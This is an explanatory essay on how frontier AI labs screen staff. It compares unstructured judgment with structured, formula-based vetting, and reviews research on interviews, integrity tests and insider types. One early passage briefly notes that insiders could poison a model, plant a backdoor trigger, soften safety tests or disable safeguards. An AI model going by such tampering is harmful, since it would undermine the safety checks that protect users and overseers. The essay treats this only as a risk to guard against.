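# Screening staff at frontier AI labs: unstructured judgment or structured vetting

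## What are AI labs screening for, and what counts as structured?

Personnel screening is how an organisation decides whom to trust with things that could do serious damage in the wrong hands. Banks and intelligence agencies have long done it. Frontier AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models (such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind), now have the same problem because their researchers, engineers and contractors work with systems that rival companies and foreign governments want.

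A lab can screen staff in two broad ways. Unstructured judgment means deciding from an overall impression, as when an interviewer talks with a candidate, or a manager watches a colleague at work, and forms a view without fixed questions, scores or a rule. Structured vetting means collecting the same information on everyone in a role and judging it by written criteria. Examples include scored interviews, background investigations and the graded vetting schemes that governments use for secret work.

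### What an insider could take or corrupt

The most obvious target for theft is a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, focused its study of lab security on weights because all the expensive inputs go into producing them. It cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief with the weights would avoid those costs and need only the model's architecture (its structure before training) and enough computing power to run it, which RAND said cost under half a cent per thousand tokens, or word fragments. The lab could not limit or monitor the thief's use of the model.

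RAND estimated that a frontier model's weights fill terabytes, but an engineer can carry an architecture, and much research know-how, out of the building in their head. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) therefore protect more than weights in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for defending labs against the most capable states. Their list of critical assets includes a model's inputs and outputs, as well as research and software that could help an adversary build something comparable. They expect labs that come close to automating AI research to earn more from running models internally than from selling access to them, which makes even an unreleased model a valuable target.

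An employee with an ordinary login could get dangerous technical information by asking an internal model for it, without copying a file. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) notes that internal models are typically more capable and less constrained than the public versions.

An insider can corrupt a model as well as steal it. Thiergart and colleagues mention tampering with a model's inputs to poison it or plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger sets off. Safety decisions can be corrupted too. Before a release, staff test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into computer networks, and somebody decides whether the results are good enough. An insider could soften a test, leave out a bad result or switch off a safeguard. Just Security puts employees who could disable safeguards in the same top tier of risk as those who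 could move raw weights. A corrupted decision is probably harder to spot than a theft, because no file goes missing and a doctored test report can look like a mistake or an honest difference of opinion.

### The kinds of harmful insider, and when each might show

Official guides and researchers define "insider" differently. *Secure your team*, from the New Zealand Security Intelligence Service (NZSIS), applies the word to anyone who has, or once had, authorised access. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) applies it only to people who betray that access. The wider definition suits screening better, because a lab has to screen everyone with access and does not know in advance who will betray it. It also covers contractors. In April 2026, a contractor's access reportedly let an unauthorised group reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter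 on AI security.

An *infiltrator* seeks the job in order to do harm. Hiring is the natural time to notice one, because an infiltrator has to deceive the employer to get the job. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes North Korean operatives who got American IT jobs with stolen identities and AI-generated images. A serious identity check directly addresses that method, but it does nothing against an agent who applies under a real name with a real degree. Standard commercial checks typically cover criminal records and past employment, and a well-chosen agent will be clean on both. The guide *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) says that even world-class personnel security cannot eliminate the risk from foreign agents.

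A *later recruit* joins honestly but turns against the lab after an outsider offers money, makes threats or wins them over. Checks before hiring can't detect an intention that doesn't exist yet. At most, they can find a weak spot, such as heavy debts. The signs, if there are any, appear during employment: new money, unexplained contacts or an interest in files unrelated to the person's job. Of the roughly 1,100 malicious insiders in Carnegie Mellon University's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2017), outsiders had recruited or induced 157, or 14 per cent.

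Martin and Mercer report that most known insiders became active after joining, and that deliberate infiltration is less common. *Understanding insider threats* (2015), from NPSA, Britain's protective security authority, also stresses that loyalties can change after recruitment. Both statements rest on discovered cases, which exclude infiltrators who were never caught, so the true share of infiltrators could be higher, though nobody can tell by how much.

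The *self-interested thief* acts for personal gain, often with the next job in mind, so the period around departure matters most. ITPro's *Employees steal data to make good impression in a new job* reported that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reviewed 150 data-theft cases it had handled. In 95 per cent of them the employee wanted an advantage after leaving, according to a post of the same name by Dissent (2014): 65 per cent meant to use the data at a competitor and 30 per cent to start a rival business. Over half sent the material out as email attachments. These figures are weak evidence of how common such theft is, because companies call in lawyers when a former employee turns up at a competitor, and the firm's files would overrepresent those cases. They do suggest looking at what people copied in the weeks before they resigned, as well as what they take with them on the last day.

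A *saboteur* wants to damage the lab's work, perhaps out of revenge or conviction. NZSIS uses the psychologist Eric Shaw's "critical pathway" model to describe how someone becomes one. A person arrives with certain vulnerabilities, comes under stress and begins to behave in ways that worry colleagues, and the organisation then makes things worse by responding clumsily. On this account, the time to notice is during employment, when a decent manager may be able to turn the person back. Grievance alone is a poor guide, though. Carnegie Mellon University recorded signs of disgruntlement in only 51 of the malicious insiders it studied, under 5 per cent, although case files may well omit such signs.

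The last type is the *careless employee*, who means no harm. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes negligent insiders as people who generally know the security rules but choose to ignore them. NZSIS gives the example of someone who emails sensitive material to a personal account to finish a task at home, and says unintentional acts are more frequent than deliberate ones. A loyalty check is irrelevant to such a person. Carelessness shows in daily habits during employment, and a lab can correct it through training or design systems that limit the harm from careless mistakes.

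How much anyone could notice is disputed. NZSIS asserts that insider threats never emerge without some early warning, which is hard to reconcile with the view that foreign agents are hard to catch. The claim comes from reviews of past cases, where hindsight can make common events, such as a stressful divorce or a quarrel with a manager, look like warnings. NZSIS adds that most people on the pathway to becoming an insider threat never become one. Someone must also report the signs. Line managers are often the first to see odd behaviour, in NPSA's experience, but MITRE's *Economic Espionage*, a behavioural study of employees, found that no more than 39 per cent reported insider-threat incidents.

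### Collecting information and combining it

"Structured" can describe how a lab collects information or how it combines that information, and people often confuse the two. A lab can collect information through free conversation or through fixed questions that everyone answers. In clinical combination, a person then weighs the facts in their head to reach a prediction. In mechanical combination, a formula or fixed rule turns the same facts into a prediction. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) sharply distinguishes these two methods of combination. Either method can be used with either way of collecting information, so all four pairings are possible.

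| | Combined in the head | Combined by rule |
|---|---|---|
| Free conversation | A research lead has lunch with a candidate, asks whatever comes to mind and decides that she seems trustworthy. | After the same lunch, the research lead gives her a mark from 1 to 5. A formula adds it to her test and reference scores, and the total decides. |
| Fixed questions | Every candidate answers the same ten questions about handling confidential work. A panel reads the answers, talks them over and decides. | Every candidate answers the same ten questions. Interviewers mark each answer on a written scale, and anyone below a preset total does not get access. |

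The top right cell covers vague facts combined by strict arithmetic. Grove and Meehl describe a real example, a 1941 scale for predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. It added up 30 items, some as impressionistic as whether a patient had an "anal-erotic" or "oral-erotic" character.

*A Tutorial on Mechanical Decision-Making for Personnel and Educational Selection* (Meijer, Neumann and colleagues, 2020) uses an invented example to show how the method of combining scores can affect a ranking. Five candidates for a management job each have four scores from 1 to 5: an ability test, a conscientiousness questionnaire, a scored life history and a structured interview. Candidate 5 has 5, 5, 4 and 3, for the highest total, 17. If the ability test and the interview count double, candidate 5 still ranks first, with 25, but candidates 2 and 4 swap places.

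The employer's overall impression ranks the candidates differently. Candidates 2 and 3 share the best impression mark, 3.5, while candidate 5 gets only 2.5. An employer who went by impression would choose between candidates 2 and 3, even though candidate 3 comes last under every formula. As a compromise, Meijer and colleagues also add the impression to the sum as a fifth score, weighted no more heavily than the others, and candidate 5 still wins with 19.5. Because the candidates are fictitious, we can't know who would have done the job best, and the example only shows that the same facts can lead to different hires.

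Most real procedures combine structured and unstructured steps. A lab might check every applicant's name against a sanctions list (fixed information, fixed rule), score a coding test, let the future team chat with the remaining candidates and leave the decision to a committee. Ratings can also be coarse or fine. *Increasing systematicity leads to better selection decisions*, a paper on recruitment, distinguishes a single overall rating of a person from ratings of separate aspects, which someone must then combine. In structured professional judgment, a common hybrid, an assessor must rate a fixed list of factors but uses their own judgment to make the final decision.

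Government security clearances are close to that hybrid. Investigators collect information in a standard way, through long forms, fingerprints and questions about money and foreign contacts. Adjudicators then consider the "whole person", as Gekker and colleagues put it, which is a much less structured way of combining that information. The distinction between collecting and combining also matters for reading the research. Evidence that fixed interview questions predict better than a chat does not show that a formula should make the decision. Likewise, a chat may still provide useful information even if formulas are better at combining it.

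### Five terms for judging a screening method

*Validity* is the correlation between a screening score and the later behaviour it is meant to predict, where 0 means no predictive value and 1 means perfect prediction. Suppose a lab interviews and scores 200 new hires, then later measures how well each follows the security rules. At a validity of 0, about 50 of the 100 top scorers would be in the better half for rule-following, as expected by chance. At 0.3, about 60 would be, assuming both measures follow a bell curve. That is an improvement, but about 40 of the top scorers would still be in the worse half.

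The *base rate* is the share of the screened group who are, or will become, harmful insiders. If 4 people in a lab of 2,000 fit that description, the base rate is 0.2 per cent.

*Sensitivity* is the share of harmful people whom a test flags, so a test that flags three of those four has a sensitivity of 75 per cent. *Specificity* is the share of harmless people whom it clears, so a test that clears 90 of every 100 has a specificity of 90 per cent. The other ten are *false positives*, harmless people whom the test flags. One of them might be an engineer who flies home twice a year to see her parents in a country that worries the security team. If the lab lowers the score at which a given test flags someone, sensitivity rises but specificity falls, because the test flags more of the harmful people and more of the harmless ones.

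### Better at what, for whom, against whom?

Meijer and colleagues say that the first step in designing a selection procedure is to decide what you want to predict, and that people often skip it. A lab can't judge whether structured vetting is better until it has decided this, because a method might be good at predicting petty rule-breaking but useless for predicting espionage.

The appropriate level of screening also depends on the employee's role. Just Security proposes little more than checks of legal status and official lists for most lab employees, a deeper review for those who query unreleased models or run dangerous-capability tests, and the most rigorous scrutiny for the few who could move weights or disable safeguards. A false positive rate that a lab could accept when screening a handful of weight custodians might be too high for screening its whole research staff.

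In outline, a fair comparison would therefore give both methods the same facts about people in one role. It would then test whether a fixed procedure identifies more of those who later steal, commit sabotage or corrupt a decision than an experienced person's impression does, without flagging more harmless people. The answer could easily differ between a careless engineer and a trained agent. Much of the research on hiring also measured job performance rather than betrayal, and an infiltrator has every reason to excel at the job.

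## Does a rule beat an expert who has the same facts?

Psychologists have compared expert judgment with fixed rules for almost a century. In a typical study, an expert and a formula each predict who in a group will, for example, pass a course or break parole, and researchers later check which predictions came true. The expert sees at least all the information the formula uses. The formula usually does as well as the expert or better, though often not by much.

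### Seventy years of comparisons

The earliest comparison Grove and Meehl knew of dates from 1928, when the sociologist Burgess studied 3,000 parolees from Illinois prisons. He listed 21 facts, such as the type of crime and the number of earlier offences, and counted how many were in each prisoner's favour. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. They were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided.

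In 1954 Paul Meehl, a psychologist who also treated patients, reviewed about 20 such studies in his book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. Once one of the studies was corrected, the rule had equalled or beaten the experts in all of them. In one study, college counsellors and a formula both predicted students' first-year grades. The formula used only an aptitude test score and the student's high-school record. The counsellors had both of those, plus personality and interest tests, an eight-page form and an interview. They predicted women's grades about as well as the formula did, and men's grades less well.

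*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour, covering outcomes from medical diagnoses to parole violations. Rules were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. Grove and Meehl had earlier tallied these studies, counting a gap as decisive if it was at least as big as the one between 50 and 60 per cent correct. Rules were decisively more accurate in 64 studies and experts in 8, with the other 64 roughly tied. Experts did better in 6 to 16 per cent of studies, depending on the analysis.

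Grove and Meehl had hoped to find fields in which experts do better, but the eight studies had nothing obvious in common. Training and experience made little difference. Experts did relatively worse when the facts included an interview, which should worry any lab that relies on interviews. *Evidence-based decision making* (Mata, 2026), a set of university lecture slides, lists a similar lead for rules of 13 per cent in counselling psychology, from a 2006 review by Ægisdóttir, White and Spengler.

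The evidence closest to a lab's hiring decisions comes from *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013). The review covers 25 samples in which experts and formulas predicted how employees or students would do. The experts knew the jobs and organisations well, and many had more information than the formula used. The table gives the average validity of each method.

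| Outcome | Samples | Rule | Rule, stricter estimate | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 9 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Promotion | 5 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Success in job training | 2 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grades | 6 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Other academic results | 3 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

A formula fitted to one group of people partly fits that group's quirks, so it does slightly worse on the next group. The stricter estimate allows for this, and on that estimate the rule's lead disappears for promotion and for academic results other than grades. Experts did better than the rule in only one of the 25 samples, in which professors rated 38 graduate students.

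Kuncel and colleagues describe the gap for job performance as an improvement of more than 50 per cent, which sounds bigger than it is. In the previous section's example, a lab scores 200 new hires and later measures how they do. With a validity of 0.28, about 59 of the 100 top scorers would be in the better half. With 0.40, about 63 would be. Four more good hires in every hundred is worth having, especially as a formula costs almost nothing to use, but about 37 of the top scorers would still be in the worse half.

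### Why experts lose

Kuncel and colleagues explain the gap with the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed in the 1950s. A judge can't see a candidate's future conduct, only cues to it, such as test scores and references. Each cue has some real relationship with the outcome, and the judge gives each cue some weight, which may or may not match that relationship. The lens model equation breaks the judge's validity into parts:

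rₐ = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

- rₐ is the judge's validity.
- Rₑ is how predictable the outcome is from the cues. It is the validity of the best possible weighted sum of them.
- G is how well the judge's usual weights match the best ones. It is 1 if both sets of weights would rank people identically.
- Rₛ is the judge's consistency. It is 1 if the judge applies the same weights to everyone, and lower if a gap in someone's work history counts heavily against one candidate and hardly at all against the next.
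- C is insight that no weighted sum captures. It is above zero if the judge tends to depart from their usual weights in the right direction.

Suppose the best formula has a validity of 0.44, as for job performance in the table. Suppose also that a judge's usual weights are perfect (G = 1), but their departures from those weights are no better than chance (C = 0). The second half of the equation is then zero, and the judge's validity is 0.44 times their consistency. At a consistency of 0.8 their validity is 0.35, and at 0.64 it is 0.28, the experts' actual average. Inconsistency alone could therefore produce the whole gap, although real experts probably weight some cues badly as well.

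Insight, measured by C, could in principle make up for this. A judge with a consistency of 0.64 would need a C of about 0.23 to get back to 0.44. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2008) analysed 249 judgment tasks from 86 papers, and Kuncel and colleagues conclude from it that C is typically zero or very small.

Researchers can work out from past judgments how much weight an expert usually gives each fact, then put those weights into a formula. The formula tends to predict better than the expert because it applies the weights the same way every time.

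Experts can still be good at noticing things. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes a study of Hodgkin's disease from when it was still fatal. Pathologists rated each patient's biopsy on nine features and then gave an overall rating of severity. The overall rating had very little relation to how long the patient lived, but a formula that combined the nine ratings had a modest one. The pathologists had seen useful information in the slides but combined it poorly in their overall ratings.

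### Rough weights are usually good enough

A lab can use a formula without finding the best possible weights. In 1979 the psychologist Robyn Dawes argued that formulas predict better than experts even when their weights are not fitted to data. According to Mata, the versions Dawes compared included equal weights and random weights with the correct sign.

Dawes and colleagues explain that useful cues tend to be correlated. Someone with good references usually has a decent work record too, so it makes little difference which counts for more. As long as every weight has the right sign, most sets of weights will rank people in roughly the same order.

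In an invented example, three engineers want access to a lab's model weights. Each has four ratings from 1 to 5. Suppose past data showed that the best weighting was 40 per cent for the interview, 30 for references, 20 for an exercise in handling confidential files and 10 for the work record.

| | Interview | References | Exercise | Work record | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
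| Ana | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4.00 | 3.9 |
| Ben | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3.25 | 3.7 |
| Carla | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2.75 | 2.8 |

The order is the same either way, although Ben gets closer to Ana with the fitted weights. He would overtake her only if the interview counted for more than the references plus three times the work record.

A manager who decides by impression can easily change the weights from one candidate to the next without noticing. Say she applies the fitted weights to Ana and Carla, but Ben impresses her so much in person that she gives his interview 70 per cent of the weight and every other factor 10 per cent. Ben's score rises to 4.3 and he gets the access. Using those weights for everyone would at least have been consistent, but she used them only for Ben because she liked him.

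Meijer and colleagues say equal weights work almost as well as fitted ones when the data for fitting cover no more than about 200 people and the best weights would be fairly similar. If one cue is strong and the others are weak and overlap with it, weighting them all equally can predict less well than using the strong cue alone. The ratings also need a common scale, or the one with the widest range will dominate the total. Grove and Meehl found that fitted weights did best across their studies and that plain sums of raw scores did less well.

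### When the expert knows something the formula omits

Meehl himself raised the best-known objection to formulas. Suppose a formula gives a professor an 84 per cent chance of going to the cinema on Friday, and then we learn that he broke his leg a few days ago and is in a hip cast. Nobody should trust the formula after that. Experts often defend their own exceptions in the same way, by saying that a candidate has something special that the formula leaves out.

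Grove and Meehl argue that when an expert and a formula disagree on a yes-or-no prediction, the expert is wrong at least as often as right. The two are equally accurate when they agree, so any difference in their overall accuracy comes from the cases where they disagree. Experts are not more accurate overall, as they would be if they were usually right in those cases.

That works for disagreements as a whole, but Grove and Meehl admit it doesn't prove that every kind of exception is a mistake. Many disagreements probably come from inconsistency, and those could hide a smaller number of good exceptions. They knew of no study that had separated the two. They advise overruling the formula only for something as clear-cut as the broken leg.

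Some direct evidence suggests that people overrule rules too readily. In an experiment that Dawes and colleagues describe, participants picked which of two baseball players had won an award. The researchers told them, correctly, that choosing the player whose team finished higher would be right 70 per cent of the time. People who knew a lot about baseball used the rule less often and did worse than people who knew little. Both groups did worse than they would have by always following the rule. An earlier study of psychiatric diagnosis had a similar result, but Dawes and colleagues note that such studies cover only a few settings.

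The broken leg is a good reason to overrule a formula because the fact and its effect are both certain. For a lab, a forged degree certificate or proof of secret payments from a foreign intelligence service might be equivalent. The lab can write into its procedure in advance that either one stops the application, whatever the total score. An interviewer's feeling that an applicant was evasive about their last job is a much weaker reason, because both the fact and its meaning are in doubt.

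It is harder to say whether a rule beats an expert who has a lot of information that the formula lacks. Most of the experts in Grove and colleagues' studies had extra information and still didn't beat the formulas, but doctors have done better in some later work. *Mortality predictions in the intensive care unit* (2006) pools 12 studies, in which physicians were better than scoring systems at telling which patients would survive. *Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination* (Colunga-Lozano, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) reviews 124 comparisons of doctors' and formulas' forecasts of how patients would fare. Formulas were better at separating high-risk from low-risk patients in 31, doctors were better in 35, and 58 showed no significant difference.

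Those results are weaker than they look, because 39 of the 41 studies that Colunga-Lozano and colleagues collected had a high risk of bias. In the four studies that compared how well the stated risks matched what happened, the formulas did better. Still, it would be wrong to tell a lab that rules do better than experts in every setting.

The doctors probably succeed partly because they examine the patient. Dawes and colleagues mention an intensive-care score that did worse than a specialist who had examined the patient, but a later version did better than such specialists. Extra information helps whoever has it, and a formula can often use it once someone records it as a rating. If a manager has watched an engineer handle confidential files for two years, the lab should ask the manager to rate that on a written scale and then add the rating to the formula's other inputs.

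Doctors in intensive care also find out quickly whether they were right. Meijer and colleagues say that good intuition needs a reasonably predictable environment and a chance to learn from results, and that hiring offers neither. Granting access to model weights is probably worse still. A lab may not find out for years, or ever, that a manager trusted the wrong person, and the manager will almost never learn that she refused someone trustworthy.

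### Missing studies and missing outcomes

Researchers may leave disappointing results unpublished, and Kuncel and colleagues acknowledge that this could have affected their comparison. It could also make experts look more accurate than they are. *A meta-analysis of the relationship between individual assessments and job performance* (2015) covers 39 studies in which assessors gave candidates several tests and then formed an overall judgment. The assessors' recommendations predicted job performance, but their validity varied considerably and the studies showed strong signs of publication bias.

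I doubt that missing studies explain the general pattern, because each comparison tests both methods on much the same people. The missing studies would have to be mostly ones in which experts did better, across several fields and many decades.

In the same meta-analysis, validity was higher when one assessor judged all the candidates than when different assessors judged different ones. This fits the lens model, presumably because each assessor weights the information differently. Using several assessors for each candidate didn't help, although Kuncel and colleagues expected averaging across raters to be the most promising way to improve expert judgment. Some of these comparisons rest on very few studies, so neither result is firm.

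One objection is that a lab has no data to build a formula from. Grove and Meehl reply that it can borrow a formula from a similar setting or build one from its own experts' pooled opinions, then keep a tally of hits and misses. Neumann et al. (2021) likewise list published meta-analyses and subject experts as sources of weights. Dawes found that rough weights are good enough, which makes this easier.

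But rough weights are good enough only if each factor counts in the right direction. Decades of data show that students with good school grades tend to get good university grades. Nobody has comparable data on what distinguishes an engineer who will steal model weights from a loyal one. If a lab counts foreign relatives or a past quarrel with a manager as warning signs, and these turn out to be unrelated to betrayal, the formula will apply the same prejudice to everyone.

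Keeping a tally won't correct this quickly. Grove and Meehl suggest checking a borrowed formula after a few hundred cases, which is sensible for a clinic where many patients have the outcome. A lab with four harmful insiders among 2,000 staff might have none in its first few hundred cases. The lab also sees only what happens to the people it trusts. Dawes and colleagues discuss a related problem on a psychiatric ward, where staff took precautions with patients they expected to be violent. If a patient then stayed calm, the prediction looked wrong, even though the precautions may have prevented violence.

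### From job performance to espionage

These reviews don't list espionage or theft of secrets among their outcomes. Kuncel and colleagues cover job performance, promotion, training and academic results. Dawes and colleagues say formulas have done better in ten areas, and the closest of these to workplace betrayal is predicting which police officers their departments would dismiss, which was the subject of a five-year study. Dismissal is much more common than spying, and employers always know when it has happened.

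Their parole example gives a better idea of how hard misconduct is to predict. In Pennsylvania, interviewers rated prisoners on matters such as their risk of future crime, and researchers followed those released for a year. About a quarter failed, for example by committing a crime or breaking the terms of their parole. None of the interviewers' ratings had a correlation above 0.06 with any of these outcomes, so the ratings were close to worthless. A formula using three facts (type of offence, number of convictions and recent violations of prison rules) reached 0.22, which is better but still a poor basis for deciding whom to trust with something irreplaceable.

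An infiltrator can also prepare for a formula, whereas prisoners can't change their past convictions to suit one. The University of Oregon's psychology department published the formula it used to screen graduate applicants and told them their chances of admission at different scores. This was safe because grades and test scores are hard to fake. If a lab published its scoring rule for questions about loyalty, a foreign intelligence service could teach its agents which answers to give.

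The evidence gives a lab good reason to collect ratings separately and add them up by a fixed rule when it screens for ordinary carelessness and rule-breaking. Those outcomes are common enough to check, and they are more like the ones in the studies than espionage is. A lab that applied the findings to espionage would be extrapolating, because the studies don't show that either a formula or a manager can spot a spy. A manager's judgment would be just as inconsistent about espionage as about anything else, and the manager would get even less feedback to correct it.

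Many managers will resist a formula anyway. In a 1987 survey that Kuncel and colleagues cite, only 2 per cent of people who assessed job candidates combined the results purely by formula, while close to half mixed formula and judgment. Meijer and colleagues suggest that many practitioners don't know the research, and that those who do may dislike losing their autonomy and the chance to discuss candidates with colleagues. People also want to tell a story about why they chose someone.

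Kuncel and colleagues offer several compromises. A lab could use the formula to narrow a large pool and let people choose among the finalists. It could also start from the formula's score and allow small adjustments, each with a written reason. The lab could then check later whether the adjustments had helped.

The Oregon department tried the first of these. Dawes found that a simple formula could have removed 55 per cent of the applicants the admissions committee rejected, without losing anyone it accepted. The next year he told his colleagues that they would see only applicants who had passed the formula, but he secretly included some who had failed it and seemed to have other strengths. The committee didn't notice, and it rated none of them highly enough to have a chance of admission.

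## How well do interviews, references and honesty tests predict misconduct?

If interview marks and references are only weakly related to how people later behave, combining them by formula gives a consistent but poor prediction. Psychologists have spent decades correlating common hiring tools with what employees went on to do, but the outcome they measured was usually job performance as rated by a supervisor. Honesty tests are the exception, with a large body of research on misconduct itself.

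### What each tool involves

An unstructured interview might open with "Why do you want to work here?" and go wherever the conversation leads. A structured interview uses fixed questions based on an analysis of the job. The interviewer might ask an engineer who would handle model weights, "Tell me about a time when a security rule got in the way of a deadline. What did you do?" A candidate who asked for an exception and waited might score 5 out of 5, while one who quietly copied the files to a personal laptop would score 1.

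In a reference check, the employer asks the candidate's former managers something like "Would you hire this person again?" The candidate usually chooses the referees, and a cautious former employer may confirm only job titles and dates of employment.

An integrity test is a questionnaire meant to predict theft, rule-breaking and other misconduct at work. *Meta-Analysis of Integrity Tests* (Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt, 1992) describes two types. Overt tests ask directly about attitudes to dishonesty ("Should a company dismiss someone who takes home $5 worth of stationery?"), and some also ask about past thefts. Personality-based tests disguise their purpose and measure traits such as dependability, with items like "I finish one task before I start another."

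For years the standard figures came from *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998), which summarized 85 years of research on 19 selection methods. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) recalculated many of these figures, and most came out lower. All the figures in this table measure how well a method predicts job performance.

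| Tool | 1998 figure | Revised figure | Middle 80 per cent of settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 to 0.66 |
| Integrity test | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.05 to 0.57 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 to 0.39 |
| Reference check | 0.26 | not covered | not covered |

The last column matters as much as the averages. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, say it is better to think of the validity of structured interviews as "0.42, plus or minus 0.24". They suspect that part of the spread comes from how carefully employers design their procedures. A lab that writes its questions hastily and doesn't train its interviewers shouldn't count on a validity of 0.42.

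### Why the figures fell

Much of the difference between the two sets of figures comes from a statistical correction for *range restriction*. Suppose a lab interviews 100 people, marks them out of 10 and hires the 30 with the highest marks. It can only find out how those 30 perform, and all of them scored 7 or more. The marks will predict performance less well within that narrow range than they would have across all 100 applicants.

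Researchers estimate what the validity would have been among all applicants with this formula:

ρ = U·r / √(1 + (U² − 1)·r²)

- r is the validity among the people hired.
- U is how many times wider the spread of scores is among applicants than among the people hired.
- ρ is the estimated validity among all applicants.

The 1998 interview figures came from a 1994 review by McDaniel, Whetzel and colleagues. The average raw correlation for structured interviews was 0.28. Correcting for unreliable supervisors' ratings raised it to 0.37, and putting 0.37 and a U of 1.47 into the formula gives 0.51. The same steps raised the correlation for unstructured interviews from 0.21 to 0.27 and then to 0.38. Corrections therefore account for nearly half of each 1998 figure.

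Sackett and colleagues accept the formula but object to applying one value of U to every study. The value of 1.47 came from only 14 of 245 studies. To calculate U, researchers need the applicants' scores, which they have only if the employer tested people before hiring them. In about 80 per cent of studies in this field, researchers instead tested existing employees who had been hired in some other way.

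That makes a large difference to U. If an employer hires the top half of applicants on the score itself, U is 1.67. If it hires on something else that correlates 0.5 or less with the score, U will usually be below about 1.1, unless it takes fewer than one applicant in ten. So Sackett and colleagues dropped the correction where they couldn't justify it, which left 0.37 for structured interviews and 0.27 for unstructured ones. They then averaged in a 2014 review, in which structured interviews did better and unstructured ones worse, and got 0.42 and 0.19.

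Other specialists dispute this. *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation* (Oh, Le and Roth, 2023) argues that range restriction can matter among existing employees too. Sackett's team reply in *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis* that they favour correcting whenever the necessary information exists, which it often doesn't. *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"* (Bobko, Roth and colleagues, 2025) objects that the new ranking compares some corrected figures with some uncorrected ones. *Issues in contrasting conservative and considered estimation* (Sackett, Berry and colleagues, 2025) rejects most of that criticism.

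Bobko and colleagues raise a fair concern about comparing different tools. The integrity-test figure includes a range correction and most of the data behind the interview figures don't, so the gap between 0.31 and 0.42 is weak evidence that one tool predicts better than the other. Comparing structured with unstructured interviews is safer, because the revision treated both in the same way and structured interviews did better both before and after it.

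*Evaluating interview criterion-related validity for distinct constructs* (Wingate, Bourdage and Steel, 2025) is a newer review of interviews. According to Recruiting News Network's *Are job interviews failing us* (2024), it covers more than 30,000 people, and interviews explained 9 per cent of the variation in their job performance. That is a validity of about 0.3, between the two revised figures.

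### Confident impressions from random answers

Low validity wouldn't do much harm if interviewers knew about it and gave their impressions little weight. *Belief in the unstructured interview* (Dana, Dawes and Peterson, 2013) tested whether people can tell a useful interview from a worthless one. In the study, 76 Carnegie Mellon students each interviewed another student for 20 minutes and then predicted that student's grades for one semester. Before predicting, the interviewers saw the student's earlier grade average and learned that it was the best statistical predictor available.

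One group of interviewers could ask anything, while the other two could ask only questions with two possible answers, such as yes or no. In one of these two groups, the interviewee answered truthfully throughout. In the other, the interviewee switched after a halfway break to a secret rule based on the first letters of the question's last two words. If both letters came from the same half of the alphabet, the answer was yes; otherwise it was no. "Do you skip many lectures?" would get a yes even from a student who never skipped one, because M and L are both in the first half.

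No interviewer exposed the interviewees who were giving random answers. Interviewers rated, on a scale from 1 to 4, whether they could infer a lot about the person. Those who got random answers averaged 2.85, compared with 2.72 for those who got truthful answers and 2.80 for those who could ask anything. The random group also gave the highest rating for how much valuable information the interview had provided, though none of these differences was statistically significant.

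The interviews also made the predictions worse. Predictions made after an interview had a correlation of 0.31 with the real grades. When most of the same students predicted the grades of somebody they hadn't met, using only background information, the correlation was 0.61. The earlier grade average alone had a correlation of 0.65. Dana and colleagues think the interviews supplied irrelevant details that led students to give less weight to the one useful fact, the earlier grade average.

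In a follow-up, 64 students watched recorded interviews and then learned that half of the recordings contained random answers. They correctly identified 29 of the 32 truthful interviews but also judged 19 of the 32 random ones to be truthful. The interviews did not measurably reduce the accuracy of predictions, mainly because predictions made without an interview were also poor. Another 169 students read a description of the experiment and ranked the methods by expected accuracy, and 57 per cent ranked a random interview above no interview.

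The dilution result may not apply to labs, because the study had students guessing grades, it included only a handful of interviewees, and a lab screening for trustworthiness has no single fact as informative as past grades. The false confidence probably does apply, because interviewers judging loyalty have even less chance of finding out that they were wrong.

A real admissions process gave a similar result. In 1979 a new law forced a medical school in Houston to admit 50 more students late in the season, from applicants it had already rejected largely on interview impressions. Dana and colleagues report that these students did about as well as those the school had first chosen, in both academic and clinical work, through the first year after medical school.

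### Can an interviewer spot a lie?

An infiltrator has to lie in the interview, and people detect lies only slightly better than chance, though many interviewers believe they would notice. In 2006 the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo pooled experiments in which more than 24,000 people judged, without special equipment, whether someone was lying. The judges were right 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They recognised 47 per cent of lies and 61 per cent of true statements. Police officers and others who deal with lies at work did about as well as everybody else.

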